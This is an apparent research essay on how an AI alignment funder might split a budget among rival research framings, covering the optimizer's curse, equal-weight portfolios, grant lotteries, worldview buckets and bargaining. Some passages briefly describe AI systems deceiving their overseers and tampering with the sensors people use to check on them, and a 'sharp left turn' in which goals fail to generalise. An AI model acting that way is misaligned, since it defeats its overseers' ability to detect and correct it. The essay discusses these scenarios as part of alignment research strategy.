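A funder who puts p between 0.3 and 0.8 knows that the evidence is thin and can plan for it. It is harder to plan for being confidently wrong. A funder who gives A a 60% chance, B 30% and C 10% sets aside $33 million for B in case A is wrong, but that plan doesn't allow for a mistake in the 60% itself. The main argument for A might be flawed, or the funder's advisers might all have learned the subject from the same few people. Funders can't list mistakes they haven't discovered, but they can consider how often judgments like theirs go wrong and give their favourite somewhat less money.

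### What wrong odds cost

Suppose the funder's odds are worthless and the three framings are equally likely to be right. As before, assume the budget is $100 million and k is $50 million.

| Split between A, B and C | Success if the funder's odds are right | Success if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| $67M / $33M / $0 | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| $53M / $33M / $14M | 56.1% | 46.1% |
| Equal thirds | 48.7% | 48.7% |

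The middle row comes from averaging the funder's probabilities with equal ones, which gives 46.7%, 31.7% and 21.7%, and then applying the usual formula. This insurance loses 2.7 points if the funder's probabilities were right and gains 5.5 points if they were worthless, so it is worth having if the funder thinks there is more than about a one in three chance that they were worthless. C starts to receive money once the equal probabilities get a little over a fifth of the weight in the average.

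The mistaken split does 8 points worse than equal thirds with a budget of $100 million but only about 2 points worse with $400 million, because the odds matter less as the budget grows.

The policy can also backfire. If A's real chance is 80%, B's is 15% and C's is 5%, the funder had underrated A, and the averaged split lowers the chance of success by 5.8 percentage points. Averaging is therefore justified only if there is some reason to think that funders overrate their favourites more often than they underrate them.

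### Why the favourite tends to be overrated

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it turns out worse than its estimate on average. This happens even if the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, because the top option probably got there partly through an error in its favour. Similarly, the lowest bidder for a contract is often the one who underestimated the cost.

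Suppose a funder scores three framings on a 100-point scale, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the framings have equal merit, the top score will be about 8.5 points too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post by the blogger lukeprog, quotes a textbook passage according to which the top score would be about 20 points too high with 30 options.

Real differences between the options make the problem smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gap between neighbours is one standard deviation of the errors, the top-ranked option is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations and really is the best 73% of the time. If the gap is two, those figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper had put the overrating at only 0.22 and 0.05.)

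*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the error is in the estimate and not necessarily in the choice. If every estimate is equally noisy, the top-ranked option is still the best one to pick. The error still matters to a funder dividing a budget, because the size of A's lead determines how much B and C receive. A funder who overrates A will give it too much money even if A deserves to come first.

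When some estimates are much noisier than others, a funder who backs the highest one will often choose the wrong project. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) simulates a charity evaluator comparing 30 projects whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives for the half that titotal calls grounded and 200 for the speculative half. The speculative projects are no better on average, but one of them tops the ranking 93% of the time, and it usually isn't the best project. Ignoring them and backing the best-looking grounded project saves nearly twice as many lives. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* suspected that comparisons between AI safety and cash transfers have this problem, because the value of safety research is so much more uncertain. Two alignment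 framings could differ in the same way if one has years of experiments behind it and the other a few essays.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate V towards μ, a guess made before looking at the evidence:

revised estimate = αV + (1 − α)μ

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of the errors / spread of the true values)²)

This gives α = 0.8 for titotal's grounded projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative project has to score four times as high to rank equally with a grounded one. With the correction, the simulated evaluator chooses correctly between the two groups about 75% of the time. In the funder's example, averaging the odds with equal weights corresponds roughly to α = 0.5, which would be right if the funder's errors were typically as large as the real differences between framings.

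Nobody knows either spread in practice, as titotal admits, and a commenter on lukeprog's post objected that the correction just replaces one set of guesses with another. A funder could also correct twice. The charity evaluator GiveWell already multiplies the apparent benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because so much of the evidence comes from one experiment, and titotal thinks a further adjustment would be a mistake. Likewise, a funder whose 60% already allows for the weakness of their own judgment shouldn't shrink it again.

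Shrinking also raises low estimates. If a funder barely understands C and gives it 10%, that figure is as unreliable as a high one would be, so it should move up towards a third. This makes sense only if there was good reason to list C. Otherwise the advocates of any theory could get it a share just by getting it listed.

### Optimised portfolios against equal shares

In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested whether optimising a portfolio still helps when the inputs are inaccurate. They compared 14 models of optimal portfolio choice, including Markowitz's, with putting 1/N of the money into each of N assets. Working through seven sets of monthly returns, they estimated each model's inputs from the preceding months, usually 120, used the model to choose a portfolio, and recorded its return in the next month. None of the 14 models consistently beat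 equal shares.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal judged portfolios partly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. An earlier draft of their paper, *1/N* (2006), gives the results for a set of US industry sectors. With hindsight, Markowitz's method would have achieved a ratio of 0.38, twice the 0.19 from equal shares, but using only the data available at the time, it achieved 0.08.

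The draft explains the collapse with an example of two assets that each return 8% a year with a volatility of 20% and have a correlation of 0.99. An investor who mistakenly expects 9% from the first will calculate that the best portfolio puts 635% of the money into it and shorts the second by 535%. Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat an equal split among 25 assets.

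Later work has softened the result without overturning it. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again no model beat equal shares on every dataset, but more models did so on some, and on one dataset Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for equal shares. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, found that a mixture of equal shares and estimated weights can beat equal shares alone when there are few assets compared with the amount of data. DeMiguel and colleagues meant equal shares as a benchmark that a cleverer rule ought to beat, not as a recommended strategy.

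Only part of this carries over to alignment. A funder can't bet against a framing, and diminishing returns limit how much the split changes when the funder's estimates change. If the funder raises its estimate for A from 60% to 65% and scales the others down, A gains only about $5 million. A funder also has three or four framings to estimate instead of 25 assets, which favours optimising. But the investors had at least five years of returns to learn from, while nobody has a past case of a framing proving right. The assets in those tests were also mostly broad stock indexes or similar portfolios that paid something, whereas a list of framings may include some that are false. The finance results are a better argument for the averaged split than for equal thirds.

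### How well reviewers judge grants

Studies of ordinary science funding give some idea of how noisy a grantmaker's estimates are. Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and around 0 if their scores are unrelated. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies in which it ranged from 0.00 to 0.50. Several covered only the better applications, such as the top 18%, and agreement was higher across the full range of applications. So reviewers may be fairly good at recognising weak proposals and poor at ranking the strong ones.

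*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts who score applications for those EU research grants, though it suggests that the quality of the applications may partly explain this. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) studied 75 public health professors and found that those shown a short training video about the scoring scale agreed more and scored more accurately than those who weren't. Choosing reviewers by background looks less promising. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they examined, such as reviewers' experience and expertise, had small effects at best.

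But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. *Registered report protocol*, the research plan for that Norwegian study, quotes a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance", and notes that some disagreement is useful because reviewers know different things. Five reviewers who all believe in Basinland will agree about most proposals, but the funder learns nothing about Adversaria from their agreement. If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten reviewers' scores removes 45% of the error variance, and averaging a thousand removes just under 50%.

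### The bet on reinforcement learning

The researchers who argued for diversification in 2022 thought that the safety field had already made a shared error of this kind. By their account, it had spent a very large share of its resources on reinforcement learning until a few years earlier. A few early safety researchers had thought reinforcement learning was the most promising route to AGI. They argued that it was more general than supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, because any supervised learning problem can be rewritten as a reinforcement learning problem. Meanwhile, most machine-learning researchers concentrated on other uses of deep learning, which by 2022 looked at least as promising. The 2022 researchers believed that the safety field would have been much better off with more people on deep learning earlier, and that its leaders could easily have avoided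 the mistake by diversifying.

This is their interpretation, made in hindsight, and they gave no figures for how the money or the people were divided. Some of the early work may also have been more useful than they acknowledged, since RLHF, now a standard way to train language models, is a form of reinforcement learning. But the episode shows how the error could happen without anyone being careless. The argument about generality was correct but gave little indication of where research would make progress, and a funder who found it convincing would have had no reason to state any doubt.

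### Regrantors, lotteries and records

One safeguard is to give part of the budget to a regrantor, someone who gives away a share of a funder's money using their own judgment. Suppose the funder hands over $20 million and divides the other $80 million by its own odds, about $57 million to A and $23 million to B. If the framings are in fact equally likely and the regrantor backs C, the chance of success rises from 40.7% to 45.9%. If the regrantor also prefers A, the chance falls to 38.4%.

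Regrantors are therefore useful only if they disagree with the funder, and funders tend to appoint people whose judgment they admire. A 2026 essay on how AI safety funding might handle a windfall warns that funders also copy one another, because backing a project others already support feels safer than relying on their own view. It recommends many small regrantors who each know a narrow area well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants already have some of this independence. A funder who wanted more could choose regrantors partly because they have a low opinion of the funder's favourite framing, and give up the right to veto their grants.

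Lotteries stop reviewers from making distinctions they can't make reliably. The kind Krakovna mentioned is a draw among the proposals that survive review, which *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* calls a two-step lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand adopted this method in 2013. *Research Funding*, a 2016 proposal for such a lottery, suggests that a funder who can afford to fund 10% of applications might put the top 20 to 30% into the draw.

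The evidence so far concerns costs and fairness. A German funder held a lottery before peer review instead of after it. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this cost 68% less than conventional review and reports 23% more funded projects from women than under an earlier procedure. About half of the applicants preferred the lottery-first procedure. These results don't show that a lottery picks better research. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches a trial that could test this, in which a British health funder would compare how much patients benefit from research chosen by lottery and by committee, but alignment research has no comparable outcome to measure.

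A lottery among all alignment proposals would also do little to correct for a mistaken view of the framings. If 80% of the eligible proposals assume A, about 80% of the winners will too. The funder would need a separate draw for each framing, or a draw among the framings themselves. A draw among framings can make sense when start-up costs are high. If each framing costs $20 million to start, the $14 million for C in the averaged split pays for no research. A funder with no idea of the odds would then succeed 23.4% of the time by splitting $100 million three ways and 30.1% of the time by backing two framings drawn at random. But researchers need continuity, and *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* notes that large groups may suffer most from gaps in funding. It would be better to draw once and commit for several years than to draw again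 every year.

Recorded forecasts help grantmakers learn how large their errors are, which titotal lists as one of the obstacles. Before funding a project, a grantmaker writes down the probability that it will reach a named result by a named date. If 30 projects each got a 70% forecast but had even odds, 21 or more would succeed only about 2% of the time, so the overconfidence would probably show. Even when a grantmaker's forecasts are unbiased overall, the optimizer's curse predicts that funded projects will do somewhat worse than forecast. Choosing some projects by lottery provides a fair comparison with the ones the grantmaker liked best. Such records can reveal poor judgment about projects within a few years, but not whether A was the right framing.

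A funder can ask outside reviewers to examine the framing. The optimizer's curse suggests that errors in a proposal's favour are most likely near the top of the ranking, where most of the money goes. A funder that can pay for only one outside review should therefore use it to check the case for A, even though funders usually look hardest at odd or doubtful proposals.

### The objection to blind funding

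All of these measures risk paying for bad work. In an online argument about government money for alignment, one researcher said they would prefer no funding to public funding, partly because they worried that public funding would speed up capabilities. Even without that effect, they expected "blind funding", handed out by people who can't judge the research, to achieve less than a tenth of what its size suggests, and they weren't sure it would do any good. They argued that the typical researcher in a field, more than the best one, determines which work becomes influential. If money attracts many people whose projects are about alignment only in name, newcomers learn from them and later funders take their advice. Cancer research can withstand this because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no such test.

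Their main opponent replied that most AI safety grantmakers already rely on superficial signs, so spreading the money more evenly would probably not be much worse. The opponent also pointed to France, which funds unusually many permanent academic posts and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, against 15 for the United States. Another participant thought mathematics was the wrong comparison, because mathematicians can check a proof, but an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

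The sceptic has the stronger argument when money is spread over applicants at random. Even if the three framings are equally likely, and assuming the funder's mistaken 67/33/0 split wastes nothing, equal thirds beat that split only if they waste less than about 22% of the money. The averaged split can tolerate more waste because only the $14 million for C goes somewhere unfamiliar. It still beats the original split unless about 70% of that $14 million is wasted. The sceptic expected more than 90% of projects in a blindly funded field to be useless, and that much waste would make the averaged split worse than the original too.

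But a funder can be unsure which framing is right and still have a way to tell good work from bad. Someone who rejects C's assumptions may be able to find a person who knows which of C's problems matter and which researchers have made progress on them, and let that person decide what is good enough to fund. The French example is consistent with this, since mathematicians rather than ministers generally decide which mathematicians to hire. If the funder can't find anyone to judge work on C, it makes sense to fund a search for a judge before giving C's researchers $14 million.

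## Dividing a budget into worldview buckets

A funder who finds someone able to judge work on C could give that person a budget. A worldview bucket is a share of a funder's money reserved for grants that meet the standards of one outlook. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, developed the idea to divide its money between whole causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare. An alignment funder needs to check each of Open Philanthropy's reasons before relying on it, because several depend on people having different values.

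### Why Open Philanthropy backed several worldviews

Holden Karnofsky explained the policy in 2016 and defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can concern facts, morality or method, and he allowed that they may be impossible to evaluate.

His main example compared malaria nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. GiveWell estimated that $100 spent on nets saved about one year of human life. Open Philanthropy roughly estimated that $100 spent on the campaigns did as much good for hens as 10,000 extra years of hen life. By these estimates, the campaigns are 10,000 times better than nets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, and worthless if hens don't suffer in a way that matters. Few views in between make the two about equally good.

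Karnofsky's case for dividing the budget required several worldviews to be highly plausible and returns within each to diminish sharply. He guessed that, at the relevant scale, giving ten times as much to a cause would achieve only about twice as much. His case didn't depend on risk aversion. He was willing to accept a high chance of achieving nothing, because a foundation that backs the wrong worldview doesn't face anything like bankruptcy.

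Suppose there are ten worldviews, one looks five times as good as each of the others, and giving a worldview ten times as much money only doubles the good it achieves. Splitting the budget equally then achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting all of it into the worldview that looks best achieves 2 × 5 = 10. The gap widens if the estimates contain large mistakes. If one worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which ones they are, an equal split achieves at least 1,008 units, compared with an average of about 208 for putting everything into the one that looks best.

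He also offered an argument from fairness. If people with different values negotiated behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever gets most of the money will also fund the causes that matter most to the others. Under Karnofsky's guess about returns, a rich person who keeps only a tenth of the money for their own cause still achieves half as much for it as they would with all the money, and everyone else gains a great deal.

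Karnofsky's remaining reasons were practical. Staff need years to learn a field, so a foundation that already works in several can expand quickly in one of them if its views change. It can also advise donors who don't share its best guess. He didn't think the policy made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for someone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

### From worldviews to buckets

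A 2018 plan applied the policy by dividing the budget into buckets. One would serve the long-term future, another would help people in the nearer term, and a third would help both people and animals in the nearer term. Each bucket's staff would use its own measure of success to choose grants and to decide whether to spend now or save. Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half the money for long-term causes and about 10% for "straightforward charity", such as malaria nets. Some of his colleagues wanted that 10% partly as protection against self-deception.

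According to the plan, a single measure could fail because the choice of unit can determine where the money goes, even when the probabilities stay the same. If the funder counts good in human lives, even a modest chance that chickens matter sends most of the money to chickens, because they are so numerous and so cheap to help. If the funder counts in chicken lives, a modest chance that a person is worth an astronomical number of chickens sends the money to people instead.

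Coefficient Giving now justifies dividing its budget mainly by this kind of moral disagreement, with diminishing returns as a secondary reason. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, which concern global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Coefficient Giving says that more information can't settle disputes about values, and it accepts that the policy will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It also lets outside donors support a single fund, even if the overall division of money then differs from the one it thinks best.

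Alignment research falls under global catastrophic risk, so Adversaria and Basinland are in the same bucket. The policy gives no guidance on how to divide money between them.

### A bucket for each framing

An alignment funder could repeat the procedure on a smaller scale:

1. Define each bucket by the assumptions of one framing.
2. Set each bucket's share of the budget.
3. Give each bucket to a grantmaker who understands the framing, and let that person apply its standards.
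4. Review the shares on a fixed date, or when evidence arrives that both sides had agreed would matter.

A common choice for the second step is to make the shares proportional to the probabilities. The table applies this rule to the running example, which assumes probabilities of 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C.

| Budget | Proportional buckets for A / B / C | Success with proportional buckets | Success with the best split |
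|---|---|---|---|
| $30M | $18M / $9M / $3M | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| $100M | $60M / $30M / $10M | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| $200M | $120M / $60M / $20M | 78.8% | 79.3% |
| $400M | $240M / $120M / $40M | 92.3% | 94.5% |

The rule does well in the middle of this range. It spreads a small budget too thinly, and at $400 million it gives C less than half of what the best split would. It does much worse when there are start-up costs. If each framing costs $20 million to start, C's $10 million bucket pays for no research, and the $100 million plan succeeds 38.5% of the time, while giving everything to A succeeds 47.9% of the time. A funder should close a bucket that is below its minimum viable scale, or keep only enough in it to retain the experts.

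The third step is meant to keep the committee of Basinland supporters from expanding only Basinland projects. An Adversaria grantmaker can reject a partial solution that a Basinland grantmaker would fund, and neither has to persuade the other. But a grantmaker with a guaranteed budget may fund weaker projects just to spend it, so the funder should let grantmakers return money without losing next year's share.

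For the fourth step, the 2018 plan described possible deals in which long-term causes would receive more if the risk of civilisational collapse proved higher than an agreed level, and less if it proved lower. An alignment funder could similarly tie funding to a test result. For example, the Adversaria bucket might gain $10 million if models trained to be honest began to deceive their overseers in a way that Basinland's supporters had predicted they wouldn't. Open Philanthropy also planned to phase in large budget changes over several years to avoid disrupting grantees, but a funder who expects the deadline in three years would need to move faster.

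### Which reasons carry over

The arguments from diminishing returns and option value apply fully to framings of alignment. If framing A fails, a funder with a working bucket for framing B already has a grantmaker who knows the field and grantees who can expand. The argument about appealing to other donors applies on a smaller scale, since a donor who cares only about corrigibility could add money to the corrigibility bucket.

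Fairness is a weaker reason. Supporters of A and B mostly share the goal of making powerful AI go well, but disagree about how to achieve it. If they negotiated behind a veil of ignorance, they would have no reason to promise each framing a share for its own sake, and would agree to spend the money wherever it most raised the chance of success. A supporter of B who turned out to be wrong would be glad the money had gone to A, whereas money spent on malaria nets doesn't achieve what someone who cares about hens wants.

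The problem of comparing units of value also mostly disappears, because solving alignment is the same outcome whichever framing turns out to be right. The funder can add up chances of success without deciding how much a hen's welfare counts relative to a person's.

Some disputes about framings do involve values, though. Someone who agrees with the commenter that alignment should mean a good relationship between humans and AIs could regard a perfectly obedient AI as a failure, and more experiments wouldn't change their mind. Researchers also disagree about method, such as how much weight a proof deserves when its assumptions don't match real systems. Evidence can influence that dispute, but people will disagree about what it shows. The fairness argument still has some force for these disagreements.

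Even a purely factual question may stay open until it's too late to act on the answer. That is a reason to hedge, but the question is still about facts rather than values, and the funder should still divide the budget among the framings in whatever way most raises the chance of success.

### Loans between buckets

Fixed shares can waste money even when the funder has set them well. Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) objects that a foundation with fixed yearly shares will value the same results differently from year to year. In his example, two causes produce results he calls greens and reds. One year's grants might imply that a green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds. The next year's grants could easily imply a range that doesn't overlap, because good opportunities have become scarcer in one cause and more common in the other.

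Suppose there are two buckets, S and T, and each measures its results in its own units. In year one, another $1 million would buy S 4 units and T only 1. In year two the figures reverse. If T lends S $1 million in year one and S repays it in year two, the changes are:

| | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket S | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| Bucket T | −1 | +4 | +3 |

Both buckets end up 3 units better off, so nobody has to decide how S's units compare with T's. If buckets can save, as in the 2018 plan, T can keep its $1 million for year two on its own, but S still can't spend next year's money early.

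A deadline makes lending riskier. If there is an 11% chance that powerful AI arrives before S repays the loan, T can expect to gain 0.89 × 4 − 1 ≈ 2.6 units, so the loan is still worth making. T should refuse only if the chance of repayment in time is below 25%.

The funder should be more careful when the two grantmakers have different forecasts. Someone who expects AI in three years would happily borrow $1 million now and agree to repay $3 million in ten years, and someone who expects it in twenty would happily make that loan. Both think they have gained, but at least one of the forecasts is wrong. The funder should approve the loan only if it looks worthwhile on the funder's own forecast.

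Sempere regards trading as a patch. The exchange rates would be "dangling", meaning they would depend on accidents such as who negotiates better or is more stubborn. He would prefer the foundation to estimate how much it values results in each cause, then move money until the last dollar spent does the same amount of good in every cause and every year. He guesses that better estimates would cost a large foundation less than $10 million, although he admits that estimates for speculative long-term causes are still very rudimentary.

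His proposal suits framings better than causes because the exchange rate between framings follows directly from the funder's odds. If the funder gives A a 60% chance of being right and B a 30% chance, raising the chance of success by one point if A is right adds 0.6 points overall. Doing the same for B adds 0.3, so the exchange rate is two to one. The two grantmakers don't need to negotiate if the funder is willing to state these odds, and even a funder who isn't can approve any loan that leaves both buckets better off.

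### Bargaining over the whole budget

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine that each moral theory has a representative who receives money in proportion to how likely the theory seems. The representatives then make any deals that benefit them all. In one example, a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Splitting the budget into separate buckets would fund a fertility programme and a contraception programme, which would cancel each other out. Both representatives prefer malaria nets to that result, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

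Alignment buckets could have a milder version of this problem with tools that both framings need. Suppose the grantmakers for A and B each value a dollar spent on interpretability at 60% of a dollar spent on their own favourite project. With $50 million each, both would choose their own projects. If they agreed to put the whole $100 million into interpretability, each would get $60 million of value instead of $50 million (ignoring diminishing returns). But if A's bucket held $60 million, A's grantmaker would gain nothing from the deal and might refuse. A funder who uses buckets should therefore pay for shared tools before dividing the rest.

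Without such deals, the representatives keep their proportional shares. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd defends this approach for moral theories and credits Karnofsky with anticipating parts of it. But he thinks splitting money in proportion to probabilities looks more like a bias when the uncertainty is about facts. For instance, investors offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered the reverse mix often put four-fifths into shares.

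When returns are constant, proportional buckets lower the chance of success. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being right and B 40%, and each $1 million spent on the right framing adds one point to the chance of success. Giving all $100 million to A yields a 60% chance of success. Giving $60 million to A and $40 million to B yields 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. A donor torn between two moralities might accept such a loss for the sake of compromise, but in alignment both camps would have preferred the higher chance of success before they knew who was right.

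Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, let the representatives bargain over everything. They use a solution from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the plan with the highest value of

(u_1 − d_1)^p_1 × (u_2 − d_2)^p_2 × …

where p_i is the probability of theory i, u_i is how good the plan is by that theory's standards, and d_i is what its representative would get if the talks failed. For framings, u_i can be the chance of success if framing i is right. If every d_i is zero, bargaining over $100 million gives A $53 million, B $33 million and C $14 million.

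To the nearest million, this is the same split the funder got earlier by averaging its own odds with equal odds. With this curve for returns, Nash's formula always gives the best split for some average of the two, and here the equal odds happen to get just under half the weight. Bargaining is therefore reasonable insurance against errors in the original odds, but a funder who trusts those odds has no reason to bargain.

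The result also depends on what would happen if the talks failed, which has to be assumed because the negotiation is imaginary. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that each representative would then spend a proportional share. In the running example, no change from the split of $60 million, $30 million and $10 million would benefit every representative, so that split stands.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a further difficulty, which they call the problem of small worlds. Bargaining over two decisions separately can give a different result from bargaining over them together. In the example of the loan between S and T, suppose the buckets have equal weight and share $2 million a year. If their grantmakers bargain one year at a time, each bucket gets $1 million a year and 5 units in total. If they bargain over both years at once, S gets all the money in year one and T gets it all in year two,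 and each ends up with 8 units. A funder who uses buckets should therefore let the grantmakers negotiate over several years and several resources together, including computing and staff.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected value, but in the published version of their paper (2024) they leave open which is better. Their doubts about expected value are largely about how to compare one moral theory's units with another's, a problem that mostly doesn't arise when comparing framings of AI alignment.

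### Drawing and counting the buckets

All these methods assume that the buckets are sensible. One philosopher who likes worldview diversification thought Open Philanthropy's weren't. Its divisions seemed to depend on whether only humans matter and whether only people alive today matter, and the philosopher didn't find either question especially uncertain. The philosopher therefore thought a bucket for helping only humans in the near term was poorly justified, but still wanted to keep funding the health charities in it.

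The proposed replacements were buckets for reducing suffering, for reliably building up humanity's capacities, and for long shots with very large payoffs. Choosing among them depends on how far to trust explicit estimates about speculative projects, and on how much good healthier and more capable people go on to do. The philosopher considered these questions more uncertain and largely factual. A commenter replied that the change would affect the health charities, because a bucket for building capacities should favour the people best placed to contribute later, and so would probably stop targeting people in extreme poverty.

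An alignment funder could make the first mistake by creating one bucket for interpretability and another for oversight. Those are types of work, and the people in both buckets might share every important assumption. It would be better to divide the money by an open question, such as the one that separates Adversaria from Basinland. Before adopting the new divisions, the funder should also check which current grants would lose their place, as the commenter's reply suggests.

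The number of buckets matters too. Suppose the funder has $100 million and gives framing A a 60% chance of being right and framing B a 40% chance. Somebody then argues that B is two framings with a 20% chance each. These may be two names for the same framing, so that money spent under either name helps both, or they may be rivals, so that work on one is useless if the other is right.

| Method | A's budget with one B | A's budget if B has two names | A's budget if B is two real rivals |
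|---|---|---|---|
| Equal buckets | $50M | $33M | $33M |
| Proportional buckets | $60M | $60M | $60M |
| Nash bargaining | $56M | $56M | $52M |
| Best split for expected success | $60M | $60M | $70M |

When every framing gets an equal bucket, splitting one framing into two under different names increases its share of the budget. Merging has the opposite effect, so if a funder combined B and C into one bucket, A's share would rise from a third to a half. Proportional buckets and Nash bargaining both avoid this problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count that as an advantage over simply backing the most likely theory, where a theory with a 60% chance of being right can lose first place to one with 40% if somebody splits it into two versions at 30% each.

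When B really contains two rival worldviews, a funder who wants the highest chance of success gives A more, as before, but Nash bargaining moves $4 million away from A because each of B's representatives would otherwise be left with very little. Before creating a new bucket, the funder should therefore ask the people proposing it which of B's current grants would be wasted if their view were right. If they can't name any, the new bucket would give B a second share.

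## If most framings miss the core difficulty

Some critics of the alignment field think most researchers work on problems adjacent to the one that matters. These critics would say that nearly all of a funder's current grants are wasted, whichever framing they support. If they are right, no way of dividing money among the usual framings protects the funder, because those framings would all fail for the same reason.

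### The objection

The most detailed version comes from Nate Soares, now president of MIRI. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) asks whether each of about a dozen research plans deals with what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work in many new domains at once, but its good behaviour won't carry over to those domains.

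Soares argues that while developers train a system, each adjustment can make it both a little more capable and a little closer to what they want. But he expects many of the later gains in capability to come from outside training, much as people today owe a huge number of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than to genes. A system could become far more capable in this way without its goals improving at all. Similarly, natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans went on to invent birth control.

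He gives the example of a machine that converts as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, but he thinks nobody knows how to build a system that would still pursue that goal after the turn. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he argued that aiming a powerful AI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it.

Soares thinks most of the plans assume this difficulty away or try to avoid it. One plan trains a second system to report what the first has learned, but the first system's concepts might change so much after the turn that the second can no longer read them. Drexler's proposal avoids the problem by building services and never a single powerful agent, but Soares expects somebody else to build such an agent first. He thinks John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is working on the real problem. Wentworth's hypothesis of natural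 abstractions is that very different minds will form many of the same concepts, which might let people find those concepts inside an alien mind. Soares doesn't expect this agenda to succeed, but he still counts it as work on the problem because success would solve a large part of it.

Soares objects mainly to where the effort goes. He considers the problem "normally hard" and predicts "death by problem not assailed". If a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas were aimed at the core difficulty, he would think the odds might be good, even if he doubted each one. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. His objection therefore supports diversification, but across different agendas from the ones most funders support.

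Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is gloomier about what effort can achieve. In a book with Soares, which MIRI (2025) quotes in a fundraising appeal, he argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. A core idea of the book is that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", meaning that developers train them without knowing how the result works. On this account, the core difficulty is that developers lack understanding, and more training methods won't provide it. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky's view from late 2021 that there was no way out "through hard work alone". He hoped for a miracle that would contradict part of his worldview.

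*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) explains how a whole field could end up working on the wrong problems. It compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on an easier problem and has results to show, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Over time, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the important ones.

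Wentworth thinks many people also turn away from the hard part as soon as they see it. His example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it. The failure then leaves no visible sign, so researchers can't find it by trial and error or train it away. Someone who notices this may not know where to start, and within seconds go back to a version of the problem in which the sensors work.

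A funder who makes small first grants and expands the promising ones, as Coefficient Giving does, could end up keeping Bob and losing Alice. But Alice did learn why the problem is hard. To keep people like her, a grantmaker would have to treat a clear explanation of a failed attempt as a research result.

### Whether there is a single core

Other researchers deny that alignment has one central difficulty. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks, and expects progress in alignment to come the same way. One researcher whose views Soares had paraphrased gave Soares's picture roughly a 20% chance of being right. Another thought the sharp left turn unlikely and preferred to work on the cases he considered more likely. A third wanted evidence that many concrete approaches fail at the same point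 before accepting that point as the bottleneck.

Experts have also been wrong before when they said that work was missing the essence of a problem. One critic of Wentworth recalled that some language researchers used to insist that neural networks were making no real progress because they had no grasp of meaning, even as the networks kept improving. Reviewers of Wentworth's post added that choosing tractable problems is often sensible, and that in many fields a few people do good work even though most work is poor.

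Wentworth and Soares haven't proved that most framings miss the core difficulty. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place, and his stories illustrate how that error could arise without establishing that it has. Soares argues mostly with imaginary versions of other researchers and says he is probably misunderstanding some of them. The two also disagree about what would help, since Soares rejects the key hypothesis of Wentworth's agenda.

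But the replies don't remove the danger for a funder. Even if a researcher thinks a sharp left turn is unlikely, research that works only if no turn happens rests on the kind of shared assumption a funder ought to look for. The funder doesn't have to decide who is right, only estimate how likely that assumption is to fail.

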